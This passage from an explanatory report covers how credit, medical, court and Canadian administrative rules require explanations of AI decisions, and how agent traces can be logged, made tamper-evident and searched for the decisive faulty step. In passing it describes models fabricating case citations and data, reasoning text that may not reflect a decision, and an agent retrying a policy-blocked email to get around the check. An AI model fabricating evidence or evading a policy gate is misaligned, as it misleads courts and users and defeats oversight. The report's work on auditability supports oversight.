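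CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, so a lender's compliance manual that cites them as current is out of date. The withdrawal has less practical effect than it may seem to. The 2023 circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency, and it took its main points from the commentary and the appendix. As of August 2026, the commentary still required lenders to give the actual reasons, with no exception for complex models. The withdrawal removed the agency's public statement of how it would interpret those rules in an AI case.

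A rule issued on 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The agency now holds that the ECOA does not recognise this kind of liability. The amendment took effect on 21 July, and National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that advocacy organisations are challenging it in court. If they win, the Act may still protect lenders that relied on the amended rule in good faith. A second rule, issued on 1 May, removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

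The CFPB's summary of the two rules mentions no change to the adverse action notice, but the rules do limit how applicants can use the reasons they receive. An applicant refused credit for "type of occupation" could previously argue under Regulation B that the criterion excluded more women than men. That argument now has to rest on the Act itself or on state law. Illinois, for example, has enacted its own standard for credit decisions with unequal effects, according to *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Ballard Spahr.

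From January 2027, Colorado's law on automated decisions will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct it, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. This would help the applicant in the loan case if the €3,200 income figure were wrong, an error that an American adverse action notice would not necessarily reveal.

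### Medicine: a basis the clinician can review

American medical law requires that the explanation be for the clinician. This approach developed from a dispute about which software counts as a medical device, a category the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that in December 2016 Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to exclude some software from that category, including certain programs that give health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.

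Software has to meet four conditions to qualify. The last, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient. This follows the traditional division of responsibility in medicine, where a clinician may consult a textbook or a colleague but remains responsible for the decision.

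Software that fails the test is still legal. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes two categories: software that is exempt and software that the FDA regulates as a device. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make recommendations reviewable, which can spare them device regulation.

According to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the condition, the software or its labelling give the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A summary in the National Law Review adds that the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify what is known and unknown. An agent that recommends a lower dose of a drug would presumably have to show the kidney test it relied on, the guideline behind the advice, and the fact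 that the patient's file contains no recent weight.

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026, when the FDA replaced a version issued 23 days earlier. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency published the earlier version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented that earlier version as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the text never specifically mentions AI.

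The FDA's position in 2026 is that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, because people can't review a basis they have no time to read. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency previously considered urgency under another of the four conditions, so the outcome for developers is much the same. It adds that the FDA still has not said which decisions count as time-critical. The reasoning applies well beyond hospitals, for example to a supervisor at the lender who has 30 seconds to review each refusal, however good the agent's explanation is.

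The FDA also will no longer enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible where medicine really offers only one option, but the clinician then has no alternatives to compare and depends more on the stated basis for the recommendation. The guidance leaves out tools that patients use directly, so someone who asks a health agent for advice at home does not benefit from the test of independent review.

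#### Source attributes in health records

ONC, the federal office that certifies software for storing patients' records, issued a separate rule, HTI-1. It required developers of that software to supply "source attributes" for decision support tools by the end of 2024. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health IT association HIMSS, lists these attributes. They include a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, the release date, and whether the tool uses demographic data. They also cover the tool's intended use, the uses it is not suitable for, and its training and test data. Users must be able to read this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

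The rule covers certified software used by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians in the United States, according to health department figures reported in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

A source attribute describes the tool and stays the same for every patient, unlike a source citation in an agent's answer. A clinician can learn from it that the developers tested a model on patients much younger than the one being treated, but not which sentence in this patient's record led to the recommendation. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the requirements to a nutrition label.

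That letter responded to a proposal to abolish them. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes the proposed rule, HTI-5, which would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would delete the source attribute requirements for AI tools, which ONC calls the AI "model card" requirements. The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026, so the duty remained in place. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the deletion would take effect together with the final rule.

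ONC's reason is a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The objection has some force, because busy doctors may not open information that developers are allowed to put behind a link. But a hospital can use the same information once, when choosing software and before any doctor sees the tool, and the number of doctors who later open the link hardly affects that use.

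### Courts: authorities that exist

A judge has to be able to trust that the cases a lawyer cites exist. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. This duty is much older than language models, but they have made it easier to break by accident, because a model can produce a correctly formatted case name, volume and page number for a case that no court ever decided.

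The best-known early example of a lawyer using case law fabricated by AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten pieces of case law that ChatGPT fabricated in that case. The number of such cases rose afterwards, despite the publicity *Mata* received.

| Date or period | What the figure counts | Number |
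|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Decisions in Charlotin's database, worldwide | 712 |
| 10 October 2026 | Decisions in Charlotin's database, worldwide | 2,184, of which 1,492 in the US |
| 2024 | US decisions that involve a lawyer | 14 |
| 2025 | US decisions that involve a lawyer | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | US decisions that involve a lawyer | 361 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a legal software vendor, reported the October total, and its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted the US decisions involving lawyers from the database's download. A vendor in this market benefits from alarm, but the database is public. The database contains only cases that a court noticed and wrote about, so part of the increase may come from judges and opponents looking harder. It cannot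 show what share of all filings contain false authorities.

Penalties have risen as well. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports $109,700 in combined sanctions and costs in Oregon in early 2026, and a $30,000 fine from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case, in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 in fees and referred the matter to the Alabama State Bar, recommending that it find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

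Some courts now state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one state's court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Searching a legal database for the case name can confirm that a case exists, but someone has to read it to check that it is cited accurately, since a real decision may have held the opposite of what the brief claims. The duty still applies when filers use a specialised research tool. UNC Law Library, citing the Sixth Circuit's 2026 decision in *United States v. Farris*, warns that tools which retrieve real documents before answering still invent material.

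In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, advised lawyers, "Just do your job and read the cases."

A lawyer who follows that advice satisfies the citation rule without having to explain how the brief was written. An agent may have drafted the argument first and found cases to support it afterwards. Lawyers often work that way themselves, and a judge will not object if the cases are real and the brief describes them accurately. In credit, the same order of work would be a violation, because a reason the lender found after the decision is a false reason.

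### Public administration: how and why

People usually cannot choose another immigration office the way they can take a loan or a phone contract elsewhere. Courts therefore came to require officials to give reasons for their decisions, partly so that a judge can tell whether the officials used their powers lawfully. The extent of this duty varies by country and often with what is at stake for the person.

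Canada's leading case is *Baker v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1999. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four Canadian-born children, faced deportation and asked to stay on humanitarian grounds. The letter refusing her request gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for them, the department sent the notes an immigration officer had written while handling the file. The Court held that fairness required reasons in a case this important and accepted the notes as the reasons. It then found that the notes gave a reasonable impression of bias and set the decision aside.

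The officer's notes were useful because he wrote them before anyone had to defend the decision. A polished letter drafted by the department afterwards would probably have revealed less. The trace is the closest equivalent in an agent's run. The comparison is imperfect because the notes contained the officer's own assessment, whereas an agent's reasoning text may not describe what produced the result.

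The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions in the federal government. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as any decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive requires departments to give notice before a decision and, afterwards, a "meaningful explanation" of "how and why the decision was made". Even careful human review does not take a system outside the directive, whereas it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

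How much a Canadian government department must explain depends on an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines the level through 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to reduce it. The department must publish the results, and from level 2 upwards it also needs a peer review of the system.

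The 2021 edition of the directive graded the explanation in this way:

- At level 1, the department could explain common results in general terms, for instance in a list of frequently asked questions on its website.
- At level 2, it had to explain a refusal to the person on request.
- At levels 3 and 4, it had to send an explanation with every refusal.

The Secretariat has since prepared changes to the text, so a department has to check the current appendix for the exact duty at its level. The directive still applied in July 2026. If a federal department had used the agent from the loan case to decide on public loans under the 2021 scale, at level 1 the applicant might have found only a web page saying that the department compares debt with income. At level 3, the department would have had to send an explanation of that particular case with the refusal.

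The scale is a practical compromise, since explaining every minor decision individually would be expensive. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. If the score is too low, both the explanation and the scrutiny are reduced, though outsiders can challenge the answers because they are published.

"How and why" also requires more than American credit law does. A department that disclosed only "length of residence" would be naming a factor without explaining how the system used it. To explain that, the department would need a trace or something close to one.

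### Which record each field relies on

The rules differ in who gets the record and whether they get it before or after the decision. So a developer who wants to sell the same agent to a bank, a hospital and a law firm can't design one output for all three.

| Field | Main record | Who gets it, and when | What the recipient still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit | Decision explanation, limited to the principal reasons | The applicant, with the refusal or on request | Whether the stated factor really decided the case |
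| US medicine, FDA test | Explanation of the recommendation, with the patient facts and sources behind it | The clinician, before acting | Whether the displayed basis is what produced the recommendation |
| US health records | Source attributes, which describe the tool in general | The clinician or hospital, at any time | Why the tool recommended this for a particular patient |
| Courts | Source citation | The judge and the other side, in the filing | How the lawyer or the agent arrived at the argument |
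| Canadian federal administration | Decision explanation and a published impact assessment | The person affected, at a time and in detail that depend on the level; the public, for the assessment | Whether the explanation matches the run, unless the department kept and checked a trace |

Under these rules, recipients do not automatically receive a trace, but a lender or government department still needs one internally to write its explanation. A hospital needs a trace mainly when a recommendation is wrong and someone has to find out which patient data the agent used. A judge reading a brief doesn't need one, because a law library is enough to check whether the cases are real.

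## Recording a trace that can serve as evidence

A lender that has to explain a refusal works from the trace, so the trace must be reliable enough to serve as evidence if the applicant, an auditor or a court disputes what happened. Most tracing software is meant to help developers find out why a program failed or ran slowly. If something is missing from the log, they can usually run the program again, but that doesn't help someone reviewing a past refusal.

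### From a run to a trace

Tracing depends on instrumentation, which is code around each operation that records when it began, when it ended and what it worked on. When the loan agent starts on an application, the instrumentation opens a span for the whole run. It gives that span its own span ID and a trace ID that every later span in the run will share. When the harness calls the model, the instrumentation opens a second span with a new span ID and records the first span as its parent. The model then outputs a call to the tool that looks up the applicant's income. The harness runs the tool, and the instrumentation opens another span, also with the first span as its parent.

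Each span closes when its operation ends, and the software sends it to storage. A viewer displays the run by collecting every span with the same trace ID and using the parent links to arrange them as a tree.

A parent link shows which operation started another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not show what a step relied on, so a reviewer has to infer this. In the loan case, the call that fetched the income and the later call that sent the refusal are both children of the same run, so the links don't show whether the refusal depended on the income.

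Spans from different products are easier to read if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has drafted field names for spans from AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* had the status "Development" in April 2026, so the fields could still change. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, where they are still in development according to TrueFoundry, a software vendor.

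### The call that fetched the income

Under the April conventions, the span for the income call could look like this. The values are invented, and the two IDs are shorter than real ones.

| Field | Value in the loan case | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID and span ID | `7f3a` and `05` | On every span |
| Parent span ID | `01` (the agent's run) | On every span except the first |
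| Start and end | 14 September 2026, 10:02:11.240 to 10:02:11.655 | On every span |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `get_monthly_income` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_03` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `{"applicant_id": "A-2071", "month": "2026-08"}` | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `{"income": 3200, "currency": "EUR"}` | Opt-in |
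| Model version | Recorded on the span for the model call | Recommended there |
| Caller, policy decision, approval | No standard field | The lender has to add them |

A reviewer can see from the arguments, but not from the result, that the agent requested income for only one month, August. If the applicant's pay varies, €3,200 may not be typical.

But the software records arguments and results only if somebody switches them on. With the default settings, this trace would show that a tool called `get_monthly_income` ran for 0.4 seconds without an error, but not whose income it fetched or how much it was. The lender would then have no record to support the €3,200 in its letter.

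OpenTelemetry's default is sensible because inputs and outputs are often large and may contain personal data. The conventions also let a developer record the content on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere for live systems that handle sensitive data or produce a lot of data, because the lender can then control access to the content separately. That seems right for loan applications.

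Other ways of reducing trace data make sense for debugging but can leave gaps in the evidence. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find a slow database, but an applicant whose run was not sampled has no trace to check. Under the conventions, software may shorten long messages and should not record the list of available tools by default, because the list can be large. Without that list, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent failed to check a credit register or had no tool for checking it.

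The span for the model call has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered. In OpenTelemetry's example, a request for `gpt-4` gets a response from `gpt-4-0613`. A reviewer needs the second name because a provider can start serving a newer version under the same requested name. The span can also record the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, and the seed, a number that makes repeating the same output more likely. Both help a developer rerun the case.

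The last row of the table matters most in a dispute. The caller is the person or program on whose authority the agent acted. A policy decision records whether a rule allowed the call, and an approval records who agreed to it and when. Developers can add such fields to a span, but each company may name them differently, so an auditor would have to learn each format.

### Why a debugging log may not settle a dispute

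Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach, and write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the verdict itself ("comply" or "violate"), r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. An auditor needs separate evidence for each of the five, and a log can contain plenty of evidence for one but none for another.

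They show why context matters with the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent had retried with different text, or that a person had approved the second attempt. An auditor with this log cannot tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or found a way around the policy.

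For the verdict itself, they consider rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that a supervisor must approve every refusal before it goes out. Call the rule π and the log L. Let F be the set of fields needed to check the rule, and S the steps whose records could help to decide it. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then

π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means that the log cannot decide the question. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes to compensate with volume. If the lender's software has no field for approvals, a million more spans will not show whether the supervisor approved this refusal. Nor can the lender take the missing field as proof that nobody did.

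Observability, the ability to see what a running system is doing, may not be enough to determine whether an action was allowed and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals, callers and the kinds of data involved.

This argument is convincing as a criticism of typical logs, but less convincing as a case for a separate kind of system. The assessment of observability tools relies largely on one 2024 survey of 17 products, and a developer can add the missing fields to an ordinary span. The lender has to decide before deployment which questions people must be able to answer from its log. Extra fields cannot protect the log against alteration, however.

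Nian and colleagues get the missing policy and approval records from Aegis, a gate between the model and its tools. Aegis checks each call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and logs the outcome. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Models often take seconds to respond, so recording approvals probably wouldn't slow an agent noticeably. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), but these tests were small and members of the team built the tool. It is also less reliable at recording the chain of people and agents that led to a call than at recording which component made it, and the researchers have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system.

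Public descriptions of agents suggest that their builders have thought more about recording actions than about authorising them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, technical documents and governance texts. Of these, 37 clearly described traces and 17 clearly described the limits of an agent's authority. Only 6 clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, and only one, which was about contestable AI in general, clearly gave people a way to challenge what an agent had done.

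One person did the coding, and the study covers only what the documents disclosed. Another 40 documents mentioned checkpoints in partial form, so the figures are weak evidence of how many deployed agents lack them. The examples are more useful than the counts. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised it to write to that recipient. A checkpoint after a payment or a message records consent too late, so the time of an approval matters as much as its existence. People affected by an agent's action often have no identifier for it, so they cannot point to the event they want to challenge. A lender could solve this cheaply by printing a reference to the run on the refusal letter.

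An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* by Chan and colleagues (2024), set out what overseers need to see and sketched ways to provide it. According to Nian and colleagues, it did not build a complete audit system.

#### Where another company holds the record

Some gaps are outside the lender's control. If the agent asks a credit agency for a score, the lender's trace contains the request and the answer, but any record of how the agency produced the score is in the agency's systems. The lender can send its trace ID with the request so the two logs can later be joined. This works only if the agency keeps a log and agrees to share it, which the lender should settle in the contract.

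Records also lose information when people copy an agent's output into emails or reports. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover some of it by making slight statistical changes to the text as each agent writes. An auditor with the right key can later estimate which agent produced which passage. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in tests with four to six agents. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tested. This might help to identify which agent wrote a paragraph, but it cannot recover a tool call nobody recorded or repair a log somebody has altered.

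Reasoning text can also be missing, because a model provider may return only a summary of it or nothing at all. The lender's log then lacks the full reasoning between the income figure and the refusal. This matters less than it seems, because reasoning text may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. But the log should record that the provider withheld the text, so that a reviewer doesn't take an empty field to mean that the model wrote none.

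### Making later changes detectable

An employee with access to a log in an ordinary database can change a figure without leaving any sign. A tamper-evident log lets a reviewer detect such a change, though it does not prevent it. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Aegis uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit value. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same value.

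Hashing each record separately would achieve little, because whoever changes a record could simply recompute its hash. In a hash chain, each hash therefore covers both the record and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the record in entry i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Writing out the third hash shows that it depends on every record so far, and on their order:

h₃ = H(r₃, H(r₂, H(r₁, h₀)))

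A toy hash function makes this easy to follow by hand. To hash a record, we add its number to ten times the previous hash, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. We start from h₀ = 0 and log three figures from the loan case.

| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly income: 3,200 | 3,200 + 10 × 0 = 3,200 | 96 |
| 2 | Existing payments: 1,150 | 1,150 + 10 × 96 = 2,110 | 73 |
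| 3 | Payments with the new loan: 1,400 | 1,400 + 10 × 73 = 2,130 | 93 |

Suppose an employee later lowers the income to 3,000 to make the refusal look less marginal. The first entry's hash should then be 90, but the log still contains 96. If the employee corrects it, the second hash should be 13 instead of 73. If the employee corrects that too, the third should be 75 instead of 93. Deleting the second entry would also be detectable, because the third entry's hash should then be 32.

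But once the employee has replaced all three hashes, the chain is consistent again. Only someone who kept the old final value, 93, would notice. The same is true if the employee deletes the last entry, since the first two still fit together. A lender that wants outsiders to trust its log should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as an auditor.

The toy function would also give 96 for an income of 3,297, so an employee could switch to that figure without changing any hash. With SHA-256, nobody could feasibly find such a substitute.

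Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain, and digital signatures. Only two of the earlier approaches they compared had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. A signature lets a third party check who signed a record without trusting the system that holds it. But if the lender keeps the signing key, it can rewrite its log and sign the new version, so the copy held outside the lender is still needed.

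They trace the cryptography to a 2009 paper by Crosby and Wallach, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Checking a plain chain means going through the entries one after another, which is slow in a large log. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so the lender can prove that an entry belongs to the log by supplying only the hashes along one path through the tree, about 20 for a million entries.

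If the chain matches an outside copy, the reviewer knows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries the copy covers since the lender handed it over. The entries can still be wrong or incomplete. If the payroll database returned the wrong income, the chain preserves that error. If the agent also looked up the applicant's postcode with a tool that wasn't set up for logging, the log never included the lookup, and the three hashes above would be the same.

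### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including who verified a match, but not for credit assessment. It does not mention hash chains or any other protection against later changes. A log could therefore arguably satisfy Article 12 and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether a supervisor approved a credit refusal.

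Providers must keep these logs under Article 19, and deployers under Article 26(6), to the extent that they control them. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the records that law already requires, so a lender has to check that law for the retention period.

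All three articles are in the postponed part of the Act, so they apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. Their start date is not in doubt, unlike that of the right to an explanation in Article 86. The exemption for systems already in service covers them too.

Waiting until then is risky because lenders already need traces to answer GDPR requests. Six months may also be too short a time to keep a trace. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract lasted more than five years, and a lender that had deleted its trace after six months would have had little to show the court.

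### How much to leave out

Keeping everything forever would be unlawful and expensive. A full trace of the loan run contains payslips, details of debts and perhaps messages about an illness or a divorce. It also shows what the lender's employees did and how quickly. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose private records, passwords and workers' actions to developers and auditors who don't need to see them.

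*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives detailed advice on this conflict. Its section on traceability says an organisation should log the information that goes through the agent's reasoning steps, the sources the agent accessed, and the services it used, with their inputs and outputs. To make a decision repeatable, the organisation should also keep the configuration, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness. The section on minimisation, however, advises recording only what adequate traceability and security require, replacing identities with pseudonyms, and setting expiry dates.

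The two sets of advice are compatible if the lender keeps a separate log for each purpose. Suppose it uses one language model for loan decisions, customer questions and marketing. The AEPD recommends a "no log" policy for a shared component like this, under which the model's own log records each request's source and type but not its content. The content of a loan request goes into the log for loan decisions, which has its own access rules and deletion period. A lender that misread this advice and switched off content logging everywhere would lose the income figure.

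Pseudonyms protect the applicant only partly. The span above contains the code A-2071 instead of a name, so a developer investigating a slow database does not learn whose income it was. But the lender has to keep a key that links the code to the person so that it can find the run when the applicant asks for an explanation. The log therefore remains personal data, and the applicant's rights still apply to it.

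The AEPD says deletion periods should differ by type of data. A lender might delete the full text of messages early, keep the figures and approvals for as long as an applicant could sue, and suspend deletion for any case already in dispute. How long to keep each type is a legal judgement that logging software cannot make.

Removing a record would break the hash chain, so the lender can store the content separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. When the period ends, the lender deletes the content and the chain stays intact. The hash must also cover a long random number, which the lender deletes with the content. Otherwise anyone could recover the income by trying every whole number up to 10,000, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. After deletion, a reviewer can confirm that an entry existed at that point in the run, but not what it contained. Nian and colleagues consider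 techniques of this kind plausible but have not established which of them leave a log good enough for an audit.

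## Reading traces and finding the step that went wrong

A lender can have a complete, unaltered trace of every loan refusal and still not know that its agent keeps making the same mistake. Someone has to choose which traces to read and find the step where each bad run went wrong. This takes people a long time, and language models, though quick, often identify the wrong step.

### Choosing which runs to read

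A random sample is a good place to start because the reviewer doesn't need a theory about what might be wrong. If a fault affects a share p of all runs and the reviewer reads n random runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n runs are free of the fault. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs, a reviewer has to read 299 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07). If the fault affects one run in a thousand, the reviewer has to read 2,995.

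In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), paid experts took 30 to 40 minutes to label the errors in each agent trace. At that pace, 299 traces take 150 to 200 hours. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault every time. A reviewer who misses it half the time needs 598 runs. If the reviewer finds nothing in 299 runs, the fault may still exist, but it probably affects fewer than 1% of runs.

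Targeted selection is faster when the reviewer already suspects a cause. Suppose 100 of the lender's 10,000 refusals rest on a wrong income figure, and the reviewer suspects the runs in which the agent requested only one month of income. The reviewer searches the logged arguments and finds 500 such runs, which include 80 of the 100 faulty refusals. That is a 16% fault rate, so reading 18 of these runs at random gives the reviewer a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty refusal.

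A reviewer who reads only this group will think the fault is 16 times as common as it is, and will miss the other 20 faulty refusals, which have some other cause. Selecting runs by complaint also skews the sample, because applicants who got a loan by mistake rarely complain. It therefore makes sense to read some random runs to estimate how common a fault is, and some targeted ones to understand it.

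### From the refusal back to the first wrong step

The reviewer first has to work out what the agent should have done, which usually means reading the lender's policy as well as the trace. They then put the spans in order and read forwards, checking each step against the information the agent had at that point.

Suppose the policy in the loan case requires the average income of the last three months. The applicant earned €3,200 in August but averaged €3,600. The trace shows this sequence:

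1. The agent requests the applicant's income for August only.
2. The tool returns €3,200.
3. The agent retrieves the existing payments of €1,150.
4. It adds €250 for the new loan, divides €1,400 by €3,200 and gets 43.75%.
5. It compares this with the 40% limit and sends the refusal.

Only the request for August is wrong. The later steps are correct but use the wrong figure, which led to the inflated ratio and the refusal. A reviewer who works backwards from the letter could easily stop too soon, because the €3,200 in the calculation matches what the tool returned.

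To confirm the diagnosis, the reviewer corrects the request and recalculates. With an income of €3,600, the ratio is 38.9% and the application passes. If the three-month average had been €3,300, the ratio would have been 42.4%. The request would still have been a mistake, but it would not explain the refusal.

The fault may also lie outside the run. If the lender's instructions to the agent never mentioned three months, the agent did what it was told, and the lender has to fix the instructions.

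Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this kind of check into a definition. They write τ for a run and set Z(τ) to 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replacing the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps to follow from it, gives a new run, τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes in a run meet this condition, they name the earliest one.

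### Why the step is harder to name than the failure

A reviewer can tell that a run failed by comparing its result with the right one. Identifying the decisive step is harder because the reviewer has to judge what would have happened if that step had been different, and may have to do this for dozens of candidate steps. In the loan case, the reviewer can work this out with one division. When an agent has searched the web for an hour, nobody can be sure that a better query at step 12 would have led to the right answer.

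Experts find this difficult too. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. The benchmarks treat the experts' labels as correct, so a model's score measures agreement with an expert consensus that may be wrong.

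People who agree on what went wrong can still disagree about which step caused it. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in the TRAIL dataset in which an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators had marked the tool's span as the error in two steps, but in the next two they had marked the span of the model that wrote the arguments. A reviewer who wants to fix the problem needs the model's span, because the tool correctly rejected the calls.

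Some faults can't be located in a single span. In another trace, an agent had to find airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video, failed, and invented them. Checks on individual spans caught the invalid tool calls and the invented figures but missed the poor search and the pointless repetition, which only become visible across many spans. The judge model scored the final span 2 out of 5, but its comment described the invented figures as correct.

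### How well models locate faults

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents share a task. Software generated most of these systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The exception is Magentic-One, which people designed by hand and whose runs have up to 130 steps.

When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the responsible agent more than half the time. But it found the decisive step in only 12.5% of the short runs, even when it had the right answer to the task. Random guessing would have found 19.1%. Reading one step at a time until something looked wrong raised GPT-4o's rate to 25.5%. For the longest logs, the rate fell to nearly zero with every method tested.

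TRAIL tests whether models can find every error in a trace and identify its type. It has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, from agents that search for information (the GAIA part) or repair software (the SWE-bench part). The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human labels on both location and type for 18% of errors in the GAIA part and 5% in the SWE-bench part. Three of the eight models tested could not process the SWE-bench traces because of their length.

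Newer work has improved on these results. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps to search for the fault. *ReCast* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna read one step at a time, as GPT-4o had.

| Reader | Decisive step found, short generated runs | Decisive step found, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, knowing the right answer (2025) | 25.5% | 7.0% |
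| Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model in *FALAT* | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time, in *ReCast* | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The tests differ, so small gaps mean little, but even the best entry in the table misses the decisive step in about seven out of ten runs of the hand-designed system. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well on TraceElephant, a newer benchmark, with 29.4% and 15.9% on its two parts. Switching to a newer model alone seems to help less than improving the search method. Researchers don't yet agree on why models do so badly. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models lack the ability or fail to express something they already represent internally.

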